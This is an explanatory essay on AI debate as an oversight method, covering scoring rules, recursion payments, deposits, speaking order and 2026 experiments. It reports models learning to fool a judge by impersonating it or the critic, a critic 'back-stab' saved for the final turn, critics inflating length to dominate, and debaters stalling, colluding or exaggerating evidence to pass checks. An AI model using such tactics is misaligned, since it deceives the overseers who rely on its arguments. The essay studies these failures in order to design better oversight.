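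One proposal is to have debaters prove mathematical claims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. This works where fixed rules of inference apply. It is less clear how to handle an argument that is both long and vague, such as a case that a new chemical plant is safe because each of 300 procedures is adequate. Engineers may have to judge every procedure, and a flaw in any one procedure could cause an accident.

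Alice needs only one argument that passes, so if a claim has both a fragile proof and plenty of independent evidence, training will teach her to present the evidence. But when every available argument is fragile, she can lose even if her claim is true. Under the October protocol, for example, an honest Alice with 51 supporting papers out of 99 loses immediately.

She would do much better to exaggerate. If she says that 66 papers support her, she passes the sensitivity test while misreporting only 15 of them. Bob has a 23% chance of picking one of those 15, and if she can defend it with similar arguments for two more rounds, she may lose as few as 1.4% of debates. The theorem doesn't prevent this because it covers only false answers to the original question, and her answer is true. Repeating the debate 190 times would have about a 93% chance of exposing her, but she would still have no honest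 way to win. A designer could let her say that her evidence is too finely balanced for the protocol, and score that answer below a successful defence but above a loss.

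## Setting rewards, prices and speaking order so that stalling does not pay

In a zero-sum debate, a debater who expects to lose has no reason to stop. Under the scheme that Irving and colleagues proposed, a losing debater gets the same score whether it admits its mistake after one statement or argues for another fifty. With the same scores as before (1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss), a debater who concedes gets 0, while one who continues with a 5% chance of winning gets 0.05 on average.

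Speaking last can help a dishonest debater if the debate ends before they run out of convincing replies. The OpenAI team's *Writeup* lists a related worry, that a dishonest debater may delay or confuse the debate to force a draw.

One remedy is to reward concessions. If a debater who concedes gets 0.1 and its opponent gets 0.9, any debater with less than a 10% chance of winning will concede. But that includes an honest debater whose correct argument only 8% of judges would follow. The reward also makes lying less risky, because a debater caught lying can still get 0.1 by conceding.

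### Gaining one point and risking two

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski tried to make concession attractive by scoring every statement separately. After each turn, the judge assesses the new statement as if nobody will refute it. A convincing refutation of the previous statement earns 1 point. Conceding or saying something unconvincing earns nothing, and a debater loses 2 points when its opponent convincingly refutes its statement. The debate stops with some probability after each turn, or when nobody has more to say.

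In his example, a person asks what to do with $100 they have found. One AI suggests buying a kitten. The other objects that the person's next apartment might not allow pets, and suggests donuts for the office instead. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious for donuts, and the second concedes. Each has refuted the other once, so both finish with −1. The second AI could have gained 1 point by replying again, but it would have lost 2 if the first had refuted that reply.

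Suppose a debater is considering a false reply that will convince the judge at first, but that its opponent will refute if it gets another turn. Let *p* be the probability that the debate stops immediately after the reply, and *L* the penalty for being refuted. On average, the lie earns

1 − *L*(1 − *p*).

With a penalty of 1, the expected gain from the lie is *p*, so lying is worthwhile whenever there is any chance of having the last word. With a penalty of 2, the expected gain is 2*p* − 1, which is a loss if *p* is below one half.

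| Chance that the debate stops after the lie | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 2 | Penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.1 | −0.8 | −3.5 |
| 40% | +0.4 | −0.2 | −2.0 |
| 60% | +0.6 | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| 100% | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

The last row describes a debate with a fixed final turn. No penalty deters a lie on that turn, because the opponent never gets to refute it. Demski's scheme therefore needs the ending to be unpredictable and fairly far off. With a 10% chance of stopping after each turn, a debate in which nobody concedes lasts ten turns on average.

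A penalty of 1 would keep the game zero-sum, since one side would gain exactly what the other lost. Demski rejected it because a debater would be no worse off overall for telling a lie that the opponent was certain to refute, and would gain on average if there were any chance that the opponent would miss the flaw.

Larger penalties deter more lies, but they also deter valid objections. Suppose a valid objection convinces the judge, but the opponent has a probability *q* of finding a misleading answer that also convinces the judge. The objection then earns 1 − *L*(1 − *p*)*q* on average. If *p* is 10% and the penalty *L* is 2, the objection is worth making only if *q* is below about 56%. With a penalty of 5, *q* has to be below about 22%.

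The same formula applies to false objections, with *q* as the chance that the opponent refutes them. So with a penalty of 2, the scheme works if opponents successfully answer more than 56% of false objections and fewer than 56% of valid ones. Demski roughly estimated that lying has to be more than twice as hard as telling the truth. For a general guarantee, even the easiest lie would have to be that much harder than the truth that is hardest to explain.

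### A lie that nobody opposes

Shah described a case where a valid objection is too easy to answer dishonestly. The first debater opens with a lie. The second sees the flaw, but expects the first to answer any objection with another lie that the judge will believe. Objecting would earn 1 point and then probably lose 2, while conceding would lose no points. The second debater concedes, and the lie goes unchallenged. In a zero-sum debate it would have objected, because conceding would have meant losing.

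A designer might not notice when the second debater immediately concedes to a false statement. The second debater should also concede immediately when the first tells the truth, so the transcripts of the best and worst outcomes both contain one statement and a concession. Demski recognised that a quick concession is little evidence of whether training has worked. He added that short debates provide few examples for training the later stages, where debaters learn to defeat dishonest objections.

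He agreed with Shah that the unopposed lie was "really bad". Avoiding it would require keeping the chance that a dishonest answer succeeds below one half in every case, which he called a pretty high bar.

Demski also came to doubt that the larger penalty solved a real problem. He had introduced it to stop liars who could argue forever, but he accepted Shah's argument that no scoring rule can help if a liar can always find another convincing reply. If lies are harder to find than true objections, a liar will probably run out of convincing replies anyway. He concluded that the penalty would be useful only in a rather strange situation.

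His scheme still has the advantage that each statement's score depends only on that statement and the next one, so training can reward honesty immediately instead of waiting for a verdict on the whole debate. It also lets both sides score well by being honest, so if researchers could detect lying inside a model, they could punish it without preventing either side from performing its role.

### The case for keeping debate zero-sum

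Vojtěch Kovařík, Carey's co-author on the earlier paper about truth-telling, argued that debate needs fully opposed rewards. In an example that Demski's essay quotes, a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but create a 10% chance of confusing the judge.

Suppose a debater starts with a 50% chance of winning. Objecting to a fatal flaw raises this to 55% if the judge isn't confused, but there is a 10% chance that the judge is. If confusion leads to a draw, counted as half a win, objecting gives the debater an average score of 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.545, so it objects. If both sides lose when the judge is confused, the average is only 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495, and the debater does better to keep quiet about the flaw. Here, punishing both sides for an inconclusive debate suppresses a valid objection, even though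 the penalty is meant to discourage stalling.

Kovařík worries more broadly that debaters will have a reason to go easy on each other if doing so can raise their combined reward. In Demski's game, every refutation lowers the combined score by 1, so two debaters get the highest combined score if they never object. Demski compared the game to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player can gain one point by making the other lose two.

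In the comments, he replied that worrying about collusion attributes too much human behaviour to the training process. If training rewards each move on its own, it will teach debaters to take the available point, even when another move would be better for the pair. That may well prevent deliberate cooperation, but it doesn't help with Shah's case, where the second debater keeps quiet purely in its own interest.

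A zero-sum verdict is therefore the safer default, since it always gives the losing side a reason to point out a flaw. But it also gives that side the same reason to make a baseless objection. A small penalty for continuing can discourage some of those objections without changing who wins.

### Paying for another round

Barnes and Christiano introduced such a charge in December 2020 to stop a dishonest debater from repeatedly steering the debate back to the same question. They called it a "recursion payment". At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they would give up a small part of their score to continue:

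1. If neither is willing, the debate ends.
2. If one is willing, it pays and chooses what the next round is about.
3. If both are willing, chance decides which of them pays and chooses.

Ethan Elasky, a former competitive debater who now works on debate for AI safety, credited Barnes and Christiano with the idea in a comment on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a May 2026 forum post. The idea also appears in a comment on *AI safety via market making*, a June 2020 essay about training one model to predict what a person will believe after hearing another model's arguments. That commenter said the payments were the same as in an existing document on judging debates. Elasky may well be right about the credit, but the rule was probably in use before the December write-up.

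In the 2020 discussion, one participant worried that the honest debater would have to pay to expose a circular argument. The commenter replied that the debater arguing in circles should be the one who pays, because the judge shouldn't trust a disputed claim by default. If a dishonest debater disputes a well-supported claim, the honest debater pays until it reaches something the judge can check. If the dishonest debater makes a claim with only circular support, the honest debater gives a different answer and waits. The dishonest debater then has to pay to support its claim, and loses if it reaches the depth limit without supporting it.

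Under this default, an endless argument does no better than no argument. It loses to an answer with finite support and draws with an answer that has none, so a debater gains nothing by continuing until the rounds run out.

### When a valid objection costs too much

The right penalty for each round is hard to set if stalled debates end in a draw. As in the earlier arithmetic, suppose a dishonest debater has a 10% chance of winning if the debate finishes properly. Forcing a draw raises its average reward from 0.1 to 0.5, a gain of 0.4. If this takes five rounds, the penalty must exceed 0.08 per round to make stalling unprofitable.

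Suppose Alice claims that an old bridge can carry a 40-tonne lorry, and Bob knows that the river has washed away the ground under one of its piers. He needs three rounds to explain this, one each for the flood records, a diver's report, and what the damage means for the bridge's strength. The judge already has some doubts, so Bob has a 70% chance of winning if the debate ends now. The three rounds would raise this to 95%.

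At 0.10 per round, Bob would pay 0.30 for three rounds to gain 0.25, so he ends the debate and leaves a 30% chance that the judge will approve an unsafe bridge. He would pay for all three rounds only if the price were below about 0.083. Deterring the staller requires a price above 0.08, so the designer would have to set it between 0.08 and 0.083. If Bob needed a fourth round, no price would both deter the staller and let him finish.

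The designer can avoid this dilemma by making sure stalling never leads to a draw. If unsupported claims lose, a much smaller price is enough to discourage pointless rounds. Raising the stakes when a mistake would be dangerous also helps, because Bob's reward otherwise doesn't depend on what could happen to the lorry.

The rule in Barnes and Christiano's update doesn't specify who receives the points a debater gives up. If nobody does, both debaters have some interest in ending the debate early, which brings back a smaller version of Kovařík's problem. If the opponent receives them, the debate stays zero-sum, but a debater can earn points by leaving out an explanation that the other side will have to give up points to get.

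Prices also have to fit the scoring system. Barnes and Christiano give an example in which an honest debater says a claim is 98% likely to be true and a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the debater whose figure is closer to the outcome simply wins, the dishonest debater wins whenever the claim is true, which is 98% of the time.

They therefore suggest scoring debaters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what turned out to be true. The dishonest debater scores higher by ln(0.9999/0.98), about 0.02, when the claim is true, but the honest debater scores higher by ln(0.02/0.0001), about 5.3, when it is false. On average, the honest debater leads by 0.086.

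If one debater puts the chance that a bridge will hold at 98% and the other at 99.99%, they disagree about whether the chance of collapse is 1 in 50 or 1 in 10,000. But at a price of 0.05 per round, the charge for two rounds of argument would exceed the honest debater's average lead. The same price would also end a dispute over whether the chance of rain is 70% or 72%, where the average lead is about 0.001. The dispute about the bridge is worth a judge's time, but the one about rain probably isn't.

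### Deposits and clocks

Recursion payments discourage valid objections because a debater loses the payment even if it is right. A designer could instead ask for a deposit and return it to a debater who wins. If Bob deposits 0.10 for each of three rounds and wins 95% of the time, he loses 0.015 on average, far less than the 0.25 he gains. A dishonest debater who deposits 0.10 for each of five rounds and gets a draw forfeits 0.50 to gain 0.40.

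Some blockchain systems already use deposits to settle disputes. Arbitrum processes transactions outside the Ethereum blockchain and posts claims about the results to Ethereum. Anyone who puts down a deposit can dispute a claim. The two sides then narrow their disagreement to a single instruction, much as in the halving protocol. Ethereum executes that instruction, and the side that was wrong forfeits its deposit. Each side has a clock, as in chess, so neither can avoid losing by refusing to answer.

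A time limit on each dispute doesn't limit the total delay if an attacker can keep starting new ones. Ten week-long disputes in a row would delay a result by ten weeks. Arbitrum's BoLD protocol, adopted in 2025, prevents this by letting honest participants defend the correct claim against all its rivals at the same time. Each claim commits its supporters to the whole course of the computation, so any honest participant can make the next move on its behalf. This limits the total delay on Arbitrum's main network to about two weeks, however many deposits an attacker is willing to lose.

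BoLD can demand large deposits because the last check is an exact computation. An honest participant who runs the program correctly knows which instruction is wrong and can expect to get its deposit back. Bob can't be as sure with a human judge. If the judge gets 5% of the final claims wrong, Bob loses his deposit in one debate in twenty even when he is right. Once the deposit is worth more than five wins, his expected loss exceeds his gain of 0.25, and he stops objecting. A dishonest debater who knows which claims confuse the judge would have less reason to fear losing the deposit.

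The exact computation also rules out obfuscated arguments, because an honest participant can always rerun the program to find the wrong step. A debater that could not locate a flaw would have to risk its deposit on a guess.

A debate protocol for AI models would more naturally limit words or computation than time, because the seconds a model takes to answer have little to do with how much of the judge's time it uses. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* proposes limiting the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, in each speech. It also warns that speakers adapt to such limits. In American policy debate, a competitive format with timed speeches, many students speak at about 300 words a minute to fit in more arguments. AI debaters might similarly switch to a compressed language that people can't follow.

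Word budgets also favour whoever asks the questions, because asking "How do you know?" takes four words and answering it may take fifty. Suppose each side has 1,000 words, and each question takes ten words to ask and fifty to answer. After twenty questions, the answering side has no words left, while the questioner still has 800. If the answers to baseless questions were also deducted from the questioner's budget, it could ask only sixteen such questions. But deciding which questions were baseless would add to the judge's work.

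### Saving the best objection for last

Prices and budgets apply to how long a debater talks, but a debater can also gain by choosing when to talk. The May 2026 post describes research at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, in which one model proposes an answer, another criticises it, and a judge decides. The critics reportedly learned to save their most valuable criticism for the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

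Waiting until the last turn can help any critic, but it helps most when the criticism is false. Suppose a valid criticism convinces the judge 80% of the time if the proposer can reply and 90% if it can't. A false one convinces the judge 10% of the time with a reply and 60% without. If half of the proposed answers are right, the judge decides correctly in 85% of debates when critics speak early and 65% when they wait.

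There are several ways to reduce the last-mover advantage, and each can exclude some valid late objections. In the bridge debate, suppose Alice relies on an inspection report that gives a limit of 40 tons. Bob could have three good reasons to object late:

- He knew from the start that the inspection took place before the flood, but saved this for his last turn.
- While checking another point, he notices that the report uses American tons. Its limit is therefore only about 36 tonnes, too low for the lorry.
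- Alice says in her last statement that workers strengthened the bridge in 2015. Bob knows that they strengthened only the footpath.

### No new arguments in rebuttals

American policy debate deals with the problem by dividing the debate into two stages. In the first stage, two teams of two take turns giving "constructive" speeches of eight or nine minutes, in which they set out their arguments. After each speech, an opponent cross-examines the speaker for three minutes. In the second, each debater gives a rebuttal of five or six minutes, which may develop existing arguments but not introduce new ones. Judges should ignore any new arguments in the rebuttals.

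In the bridge debate, this rule would exclude Bob's point about the flood if he saved it for his rebuttal. This is intended, and training should teach him to mention the flood earlier. But the rule would also exclude his discovery about the tons, which he couldn't have mentioned earlier because he hadn't noticed it. The rule would penalize him for being slow, even though he was honest and right.

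Elasky suggests a version for debates in ordinary text. Both sides set out their full case at the start, and may then make a new argument only in direct response to something new from the other side. Bob can then answer Alice's late claim about the strengthening work, but still can't raise the mistake about the tons. The judge also has to decide what counts as new, which is as difficult as recognising a reworded question.

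Setting out the full case at the beginning also gives up the main benefit of recursion, which is that debaters can use arguments too long to write down. For recursive debates, Elasky suggests requiring every objection to concern the claim currently in dispute. This prevents a debater from attacking an earlier part of the argument at the end. But sometimes a debater notices a faulty inference only after seeing the details underneath, when the rule no longer allows it to go back.

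### Simultaneous statements

The OpenAI team had both debaters write at the same time, partly because it worried that moving first or last could give one of them an advantage. Neither debater could wait to see the other's move and adapt to it.

Simultaneous statements remove the advantage of knowing more than the opponent in the last round, but Elasky notes that both sides may still save their best arguments for it. Bob could still raise the flood or the tons in his last statement, and Alice would have no chance to answer. He couldn't respond to her claim about the 2015 work, because he would have finished writing before he saw it. Simultaneous statements therefore treat the debaters equally, but they exclude every valid reply to what either side says at the end.

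### Reversing the order

Policy debate also reverses the speaking order between the constructive speeches and the rebuttals. The affirmative team, which has to prove its case, gives the first constructive speech and the last rebuttal. The negative team therefore gives the last constructive speech and the first rebuttal, with only a cross-examination in between. In the high-school version, the next affirmative speaker has five minutes to answer thirteen minutes of opposing speeches.

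If Alice is on the affirmative side, she gets the last word, so Bob can't end the debate with an objection she has no chance to answer. It also means he can't correct her claim about the strengthening work. The ban on new arguments is supposed to stop her from making that claim, but it relies on the judge to notice that the claim is new.

In policy debate, it makes sense to give the last word to the side with the burden of proof, but it is less clear who should speak last when two AI systems defend rival answers. AI debates are easy to rerun, so a designer could try both orders. If the same system wins both times, the order probably didn't decide the result. If whoever speaks last wins each time, the verdicts are unreliable, and the designer still doesn't know which answer is right.

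### A right of reply

The protocol could also let Alice answer any new objection that Bob raises in his last turn. This would allow all three of his objections, and the judge would hear her reply to each. But if Alice mentions the strengthening work for the first time in one of those replies, Bob has no turn left to give his valid answer. Giving him another turn would give Alice something new to answer.

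Recursion payments can limit these replies. Elasky points out that if Bob saves a bad objection for the end, Alice can pay a small part of her score to explain what is wrong with it, so Bob would gain little by waiting. If Alice's explanation is false, Bob can pay to answer it, as long as rounds remain.

| Remedy | The flood, which Bob saved | The tons, which he noticed late | Alice's last-minute claim about the strengthening work |
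|---|---|---|---|
| No new arguments in rebuttals | Excluded | Excluded | Bob may reply only if the rule exempts answers to new claims |
| Simultaneous last statements | Allowed | Allowed | Bob can't reply |
| Alice speaks last | Allowed in Bob's last turn | Allowed in Bob's last turn | Bob can't reply |
| Free right of reply for Alice | Allowed | Allowed | Bob can't reply if she makes the claim in her reply |
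| Another round for a price | Allowed if worth the price | Allowed if worth the price | Bob may reply if it is worth the price and rounds remain |

For recursive debates, paying for another round seems the best of these remedies, because it doesn't exclude an objection just for being late. It works well if the price is low and stalling can't produce a draw, but less well if an objection takes many rounds to explain. A ban on new arguments suits short debates better, if both sides can write out their full case. Even there, a designer should probably exempt flaws a debater could not reasonably have found earlier, although the judge may find it hard to tell those from flaws the debater knew about and held back.

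Comments on the May 2026 post give reasons to be cautious about borrowing more from human debate. David Africa, a former parliamentary debate champion, thinks competitive formats reveal more about how debate fails than about how to fix it. He recalls that speakers talked very quickly and misused phrases such as "structural reasons" because judges rewarded them for it. Elasky adds that in the most competitive American formats, debaters often don't discuss the announced topic.

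Africa also warns that extra roles and rules could weaken self-play, in which copies of one model train by debating each other. If the two sides have different tasks, it is harder to work out which strategy training will favour, so he would want a strong reason for each additional rule. The post's author accepted that self-play might take a borrowed format in unexpected directions, and proposed comparing its results with those of a simpler protocol.

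## Testing whether the rules cut off valid objections

A designer can test whether a rule helps by running the same debates with and without it. Researchers made several such comparisons in 2026, mostly between longer and shorter debates. They chose programming, maths and logic problems because a computer can check the answers, which shows when the judge was wrong.

Earlier experiments gave mixed results on how long a debate should be. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people debate questions about passages from QuALITY, the reading dataset Guan and Hou used. Neither one nor two turns of debate made judges significantly more accurate. Michael and colleagues got better results in 2023 with strong human debaters, though not with GPT-4 as a debater. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate between language models helped a judge who couldn't see the passage, while Kenton and colleagues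 found weaker effects when the judge had the same information as the debaters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* warns against comparing these results directly, because the protocols, tasks and judges differed.

### Adding more speeches

The shortest debate in the 2026 experiments has two speeches. Alice proposes a solution and Bob criticises it. A third speech lets Alice reply.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems. The same model played both Alice and Bob. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training and voted eight times on each debate. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob got the rest.

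When Alice trained without Bob, she learned to fool the judge. Her accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while her rewards kept rising, and well before the end of training about 90% of her solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. With one critique from Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that result and training without Bob.

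Letting Alice reply to Bob made no difference in early tests with this judge. It helped after the team weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its visible answer to fewer than fifty words. With three speeches, Alice was nearly as accurate under the weakened judge as she had been with two speeches under the normal one.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied the same question without training a model. It had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. It then calculated what would happen if each side used its attempt that scored best with the judge. This method, called "best-of-N", imitates training because it favours whatever the judge rewards. The main judge was Qwen3.6-35B, which answered only yes or no. The group repeated the analysis with other judges and with GPT-5.4-mini and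 GLM-5.2 as debaters.

The test used only 28 problems, from three sources. On the programming problems, choosing solutions to please the judge made Alice win more often but be right less often. Adding a critique removed this effect, and adding a reply made her more accurate still. Replies also helped on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. On proofs in Lean, though, a reply made Alice win more often but lowered her accuracy.

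Longer debates could help simply because the models write more. To check this, Arcadia gave Alice the same number of extra tokens to think with before answering. Debate still did better on the programming problems and the puzzles, but extra thinking did better on the Lean proofs.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that a single critique was enough. Their critic could agree or disagree with the proposed solution, and then both sides wrote further replies at the same time. The table shows how well the judge told right solutions from wrong ones, measured by macro-F1. This is the average of the judge's scores for recognising right solutions and wrong ones, and a perfect judge gets 1.

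| Task | Debaters / judge | Solution only | With one critique | With further replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
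| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

One critique raised the score by 0.07 to 0.19 in four of the eight rows and changed it little in the others. Further replies changed it by less than 0.02 in every row except one, where it fell by 0.05.

This probably doesn't contradict the other two experiments. Elasky and colleagues didn't train or select debaters to win, so their proposers couldn't learn to fool the judge. In the DeepMind and Arcadia experiments, replies helped most when the judge was weak or Alice had many attempts to get its approval. A designer who only wants a verdict on one answer may therefore need just one critique, but this is a poor reason to drop replies from training.

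### Objections saved for the last speech

In the MATS experiment where critics learned to save their criticism for the final turn, the debaters were trained from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small open model. They debated the harder problems in MATH, a set of competition math questions. The judge was the weaker Llama 3.1 8B in some runs and the debaters' original model in others. The critic spoke once in the short version of the debate, and in the long version the proposer replied and the critic spoke again.

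The proposed solutions became more accurate in every run. With the weaker judge, both versions of debate did better than training without a critic and worse than training on the correct answers. But in the long version, after about 50 training steps, the weaker judge began to reject many more correct solutions. The critic had learned to say in its first speech that the solution seemed right and then condemn it in its last, which the researchers called a "back-stab". The stronger judge also began to reject more correct solutions, but more slowly.

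The late criticisms were mostly spurious, so the experiment is better evidence of a last-mover advantage than of valid objections being raised late. It also used only one random seed. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that the debaters could solve most of these problems before training, which may be why the researchers limited the debaters' reasoning to 768 tokens.

All these results on length are harder to interpret because most of the experiments also changed who had the last word when they added speeches.

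| Experiment | Shorter version ends with | Longer version ends with | Effect of the extra speeches |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, weakened judge | Bob's critique | Alice's reply | The judge stays accurate for longer |
| Arcadia | Bob's critique | Alice's reply | Alice is more accurate on two of three tasks |
| Elasky and colleagues | The critic's opening | Both sides at once | Almost none |
| MATS | The critic's only speech | The critic's second speech | The judge rejects more correct solutions as training goes on |

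Alice's reply may have helped because the judge heard more argument, or because Bob no longer had the last word. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to run debates of three and four speeches and vary which side speaks last at each length.

### Limits on the critic's words

In the DeepMind team's early runs, which had no limit on the length of Bob's speech, his critiques grew longer until he won almost every debate. Accuracy would then collapse, according to a post by members of the team about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. So the team penalised Bob for every word above a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. All three limits gave similar accuracy, though with 150 words Bob began to use bold type and emphatic language, and sometimes dominated the debate.

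In the post, the team acknowledges that the 150-word limit may also stop Bob from making some substantive criticisms. His hidden reasoning had no such limit, so he could look for a mistake for as long as he liked but had to explain it briefly. The team didn't measure how often this kept him from making a valid objection. One way to measure it would be to collect critiques that point to a real mistake but fail to convince the judge, let Bob add another 150 words, and count how many verdicts change.

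Prompt instructions were a poor substitute for enforced limits. In one prompt, Bob was instructed to confirm correct solutions and told that misleading the judge was a failure of his role. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when he behaved the same way as he did under a prompt to give the strongest evidence against Alice. A ban on repeated or baseless objections would probably lose its effect in the same way if it appeared only in the prompt, so either a program has to enforce it or the reward has to depend on it.

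The team also tried letting debates end in a draw and briefly reported that this worked no better than training without Bob. Critics that didn't learn alongside Alice did no better either, so the team concluded that Bob has to train with her.

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Arcadia's finding that choosing the best of ten critiques, rather than an ordinary one, made no measurable difference to Alice's accuracy. Arcadia's method could have missed a small benefit, because its estimates become noisier as the selection gets stricter. It also put much less pressure on the critic than real training does. Over many training steps, Alice can learn which mistakes a fixed critic always misses, but Arcadia only picked the best of 20 solutions, which gives her less opportunity to do so. One of the researchers later commented that averaging the judge's scores over several critiques helped a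 lot, while picking the harshest critique added little. A designer with a limited budget could therefore start with several independent critiques.

### Valid objections that fail to persuade

A debater can raise a valid objection that the rules allow and still lose. Arcadia's critics had no private space to think, so they worked out their objections in front of the judge. They would often raise a "flaw", realise it wasn't one, and go on to the next. If they eventually found a real mistake, the judge was already suspicious of them. Penalising false objections, or allowing only a few, would make this worse unless debaters can check their ideas in private.

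One of Arcadia's programming problems shows that a critique's success may depend little on its accuracy. In it, a walker moves at random along the branches of a tree until it has visited every point. Sonnet guessed a formula for the average number of steps. In a very small case, where the walker starts at a centre with two neighbours, the formula gives 6.

The correct answer is 5. The first step reaches one neighbour, the second returns to the centre, and reaching the other neighbour then takes three more steps on average. One critic calculated 6, concluded that the formula had matched by accident, and left the judge 59% confident in the program. Another calculated 4, concluded that the formula was wrong, and reduced the judge's confidence to zero. Arcadia presents the second critique as a successful counterexample. The second critic was right that the formula was wrong, but both critics'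 calculations were off by one.

A judge who worked out the small case would have noticed both errors. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts to see whether judges do such checks. gpt-oss-20B had checked the solution itself in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one, when it tended to summarise what the critic had said instead. The judges in the pairings that benefited from debate checked at least 78% of the time in every format.

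Even a judge that checks its verdicts may rely heavily on the critic. On code, Qwen3.5-35B's recall, roughly the share of cases it labelled correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The gap may partly reflect critics making mistakes on harder problems, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges mostly accept the critic's opinion without scrutiny. If so, the share of valid objections a judge accepts is weak evidence of good judgement unless the share of invalid ones it accepts is also measured.

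### Repeats and early stopping

None of these 2026 experiments varied a cap on repeated challenges. Each debate had a fixed number of speeches, so a debater couldn't keep asking the same question indefinitely. Someone may have tested such a cap elsewhere, but designers can't use these results to choose one. They also can't use them to choose a depth limit, because the debates weren't recursive. Arcadia's list of next steps includes protocols that split a problem into sub-claims.

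The fixed number of speeches also means that none of these debates could stop early. The judges in Michael and colleagues' 2023 experiment could decide when to end a debate. A program could also make this decision, using a method called adaptive stopping, by asking the judge for a probability after each round and ending the debate when that probability stops changing.

Whether adaptive stopping is a good idea depends on its purpose. In some setups, several models discuss a question and then vote on the answer, without a judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* cites a 2024 result by Huang and colleagues that this works no better for reasoning than a majority vote among the same number of responses. If more discussion adds little, stopping as soon as the models agree saves computation and loses little accuracy.

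In oversight, a verdict may be stable only because an important objection isn't finished. In the old bridge example, Bob gives three rounds of evidence that the river has damaged the bridge. Suppose the judge starts out 80% sure that the bridge will hold. After the flood records, this falls to 78%, since floods don't damage every bridge. After the diver's report, it falls to 77%, because the judge can't tell how serious the damage is. Once Bob explains what the damage means for the bridge's strength, it falls to 15%. A program that stops after two changes of less than five percentage points would approve the bridge before Bob gave that explanation.

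A safer rule would end the debate early only if both debaters choose to stop, as with recursion payments. A designer who prefers an automatic rule can audit it by running a random sample of the stopped debates to full length. Suppose the rule stops 1,000 debates early, the designer audits 100 of them, and the verdict changes from wrong to right in 4. The rule then loses roughly 40 correct verdicts per 1,000 stopped debates, though the sample is so small that the true number could be anywhere from about 10 to 100. The designer can compare that loss with the computation saved.

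### Planting a known flaw

Testers can tell whether a rule cuts off valid objections only if they know which objections are valid. The simplest way to know is to take correct arguments and plant one flaw in each. For example, the argument about catching the six o'clock film could give the wrong departure time (a false sub-claim), ignore the walk from the bus stop (a faulty inference step) or treat the depot's time as the time at the group's own stop (ambiguous wording).

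Each planted flaw should make the conclusion false. Otherwise a judge could correctly accept both the objection and the conclusion, as in the wet pavement example. The test also needs debates over sound arguments, in which the opponent still gets a reward for winning. These debates show how much stalling and baseless objection the rules allow.

The test could then run as follows:

1. Prepare 100 arguments with each type of flaw and 300 sound ones.
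2. Choose the rules to vary. Two depth limits, three caps on challenges to the same claim and two speaking orders make 12 combinations.
3. Train debaters under each combination, since untrained ones may not have discovered its loopholes.
4. Tell the honest debater where the planted flaw is, and run all 600 debates under each combination, 7,200 in total.
5. Record each time a rule stops the honest debater from raising the flaw or arguing it through to a decision.
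6. Restore the debate to that moment, lift the rule, and let the debate finish.
7. Repeat some of the debates without telling the honest debater about the flaw.

Telling the honest debater about the flaw separates the effect of the rules from the difficulty of finding mistakes. If the debater knows the flaw and still loses, the cause must be the rules, the judge, or a bad explanation of the flaw. Lifting the rule helps show which. If the verdict changes from wrong to right, the rule was probably the cause. If the judge still accepts the flawed argument, a looser rule wouldn't have helped. Debaters and judges answer somewhat differently each time, so the designer should finish each restored debate several times with the rule and several times without it.

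For each combination, the designer needs to measure the share of valid objections lost, debates stalled, and verdicts that were wrong. An objection counts as lost if a rule stopped it before the judge decided on it. A debate counts as stalled if it runs out of rounds before reaching a leaf claim. The designer should separate wrong verdicts that accept a flawed argument from those that reject a sound one. The designer should also read a sample of the correct verdicts, because a judge can reject a faulty solution because of a faulty objection, as the random walk showed.

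Training debaters for all 12 combinations needn't be very expensive with small models. The MATS researchers estimated that 100 training steps cost about $250. Arcadia spent about $500 on debaters for a single problem because it used a much stronger model and generated more than 50,000 speeches. The cost of its method also rises rapidly with each round, so it suits a first comparison of short debates better than a test of depth limits.

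Planted flaws may be easier to explain than the mistakes models make themselves, so the designer should also include some arguments with unplanted mistakes that a computer check found. Obfuscated arguments need a separate test in which nobody tells the honest debater where the flaw is. For example, the test could use a large number that both sides know isn't prime but can't factor.

### Reading the results

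The following results are invented. They cover five of the 12 combinations, with 300 flawed and 300 sound arguments for each. Alice defends the argument and speaks last in every row except E, where Bob does.

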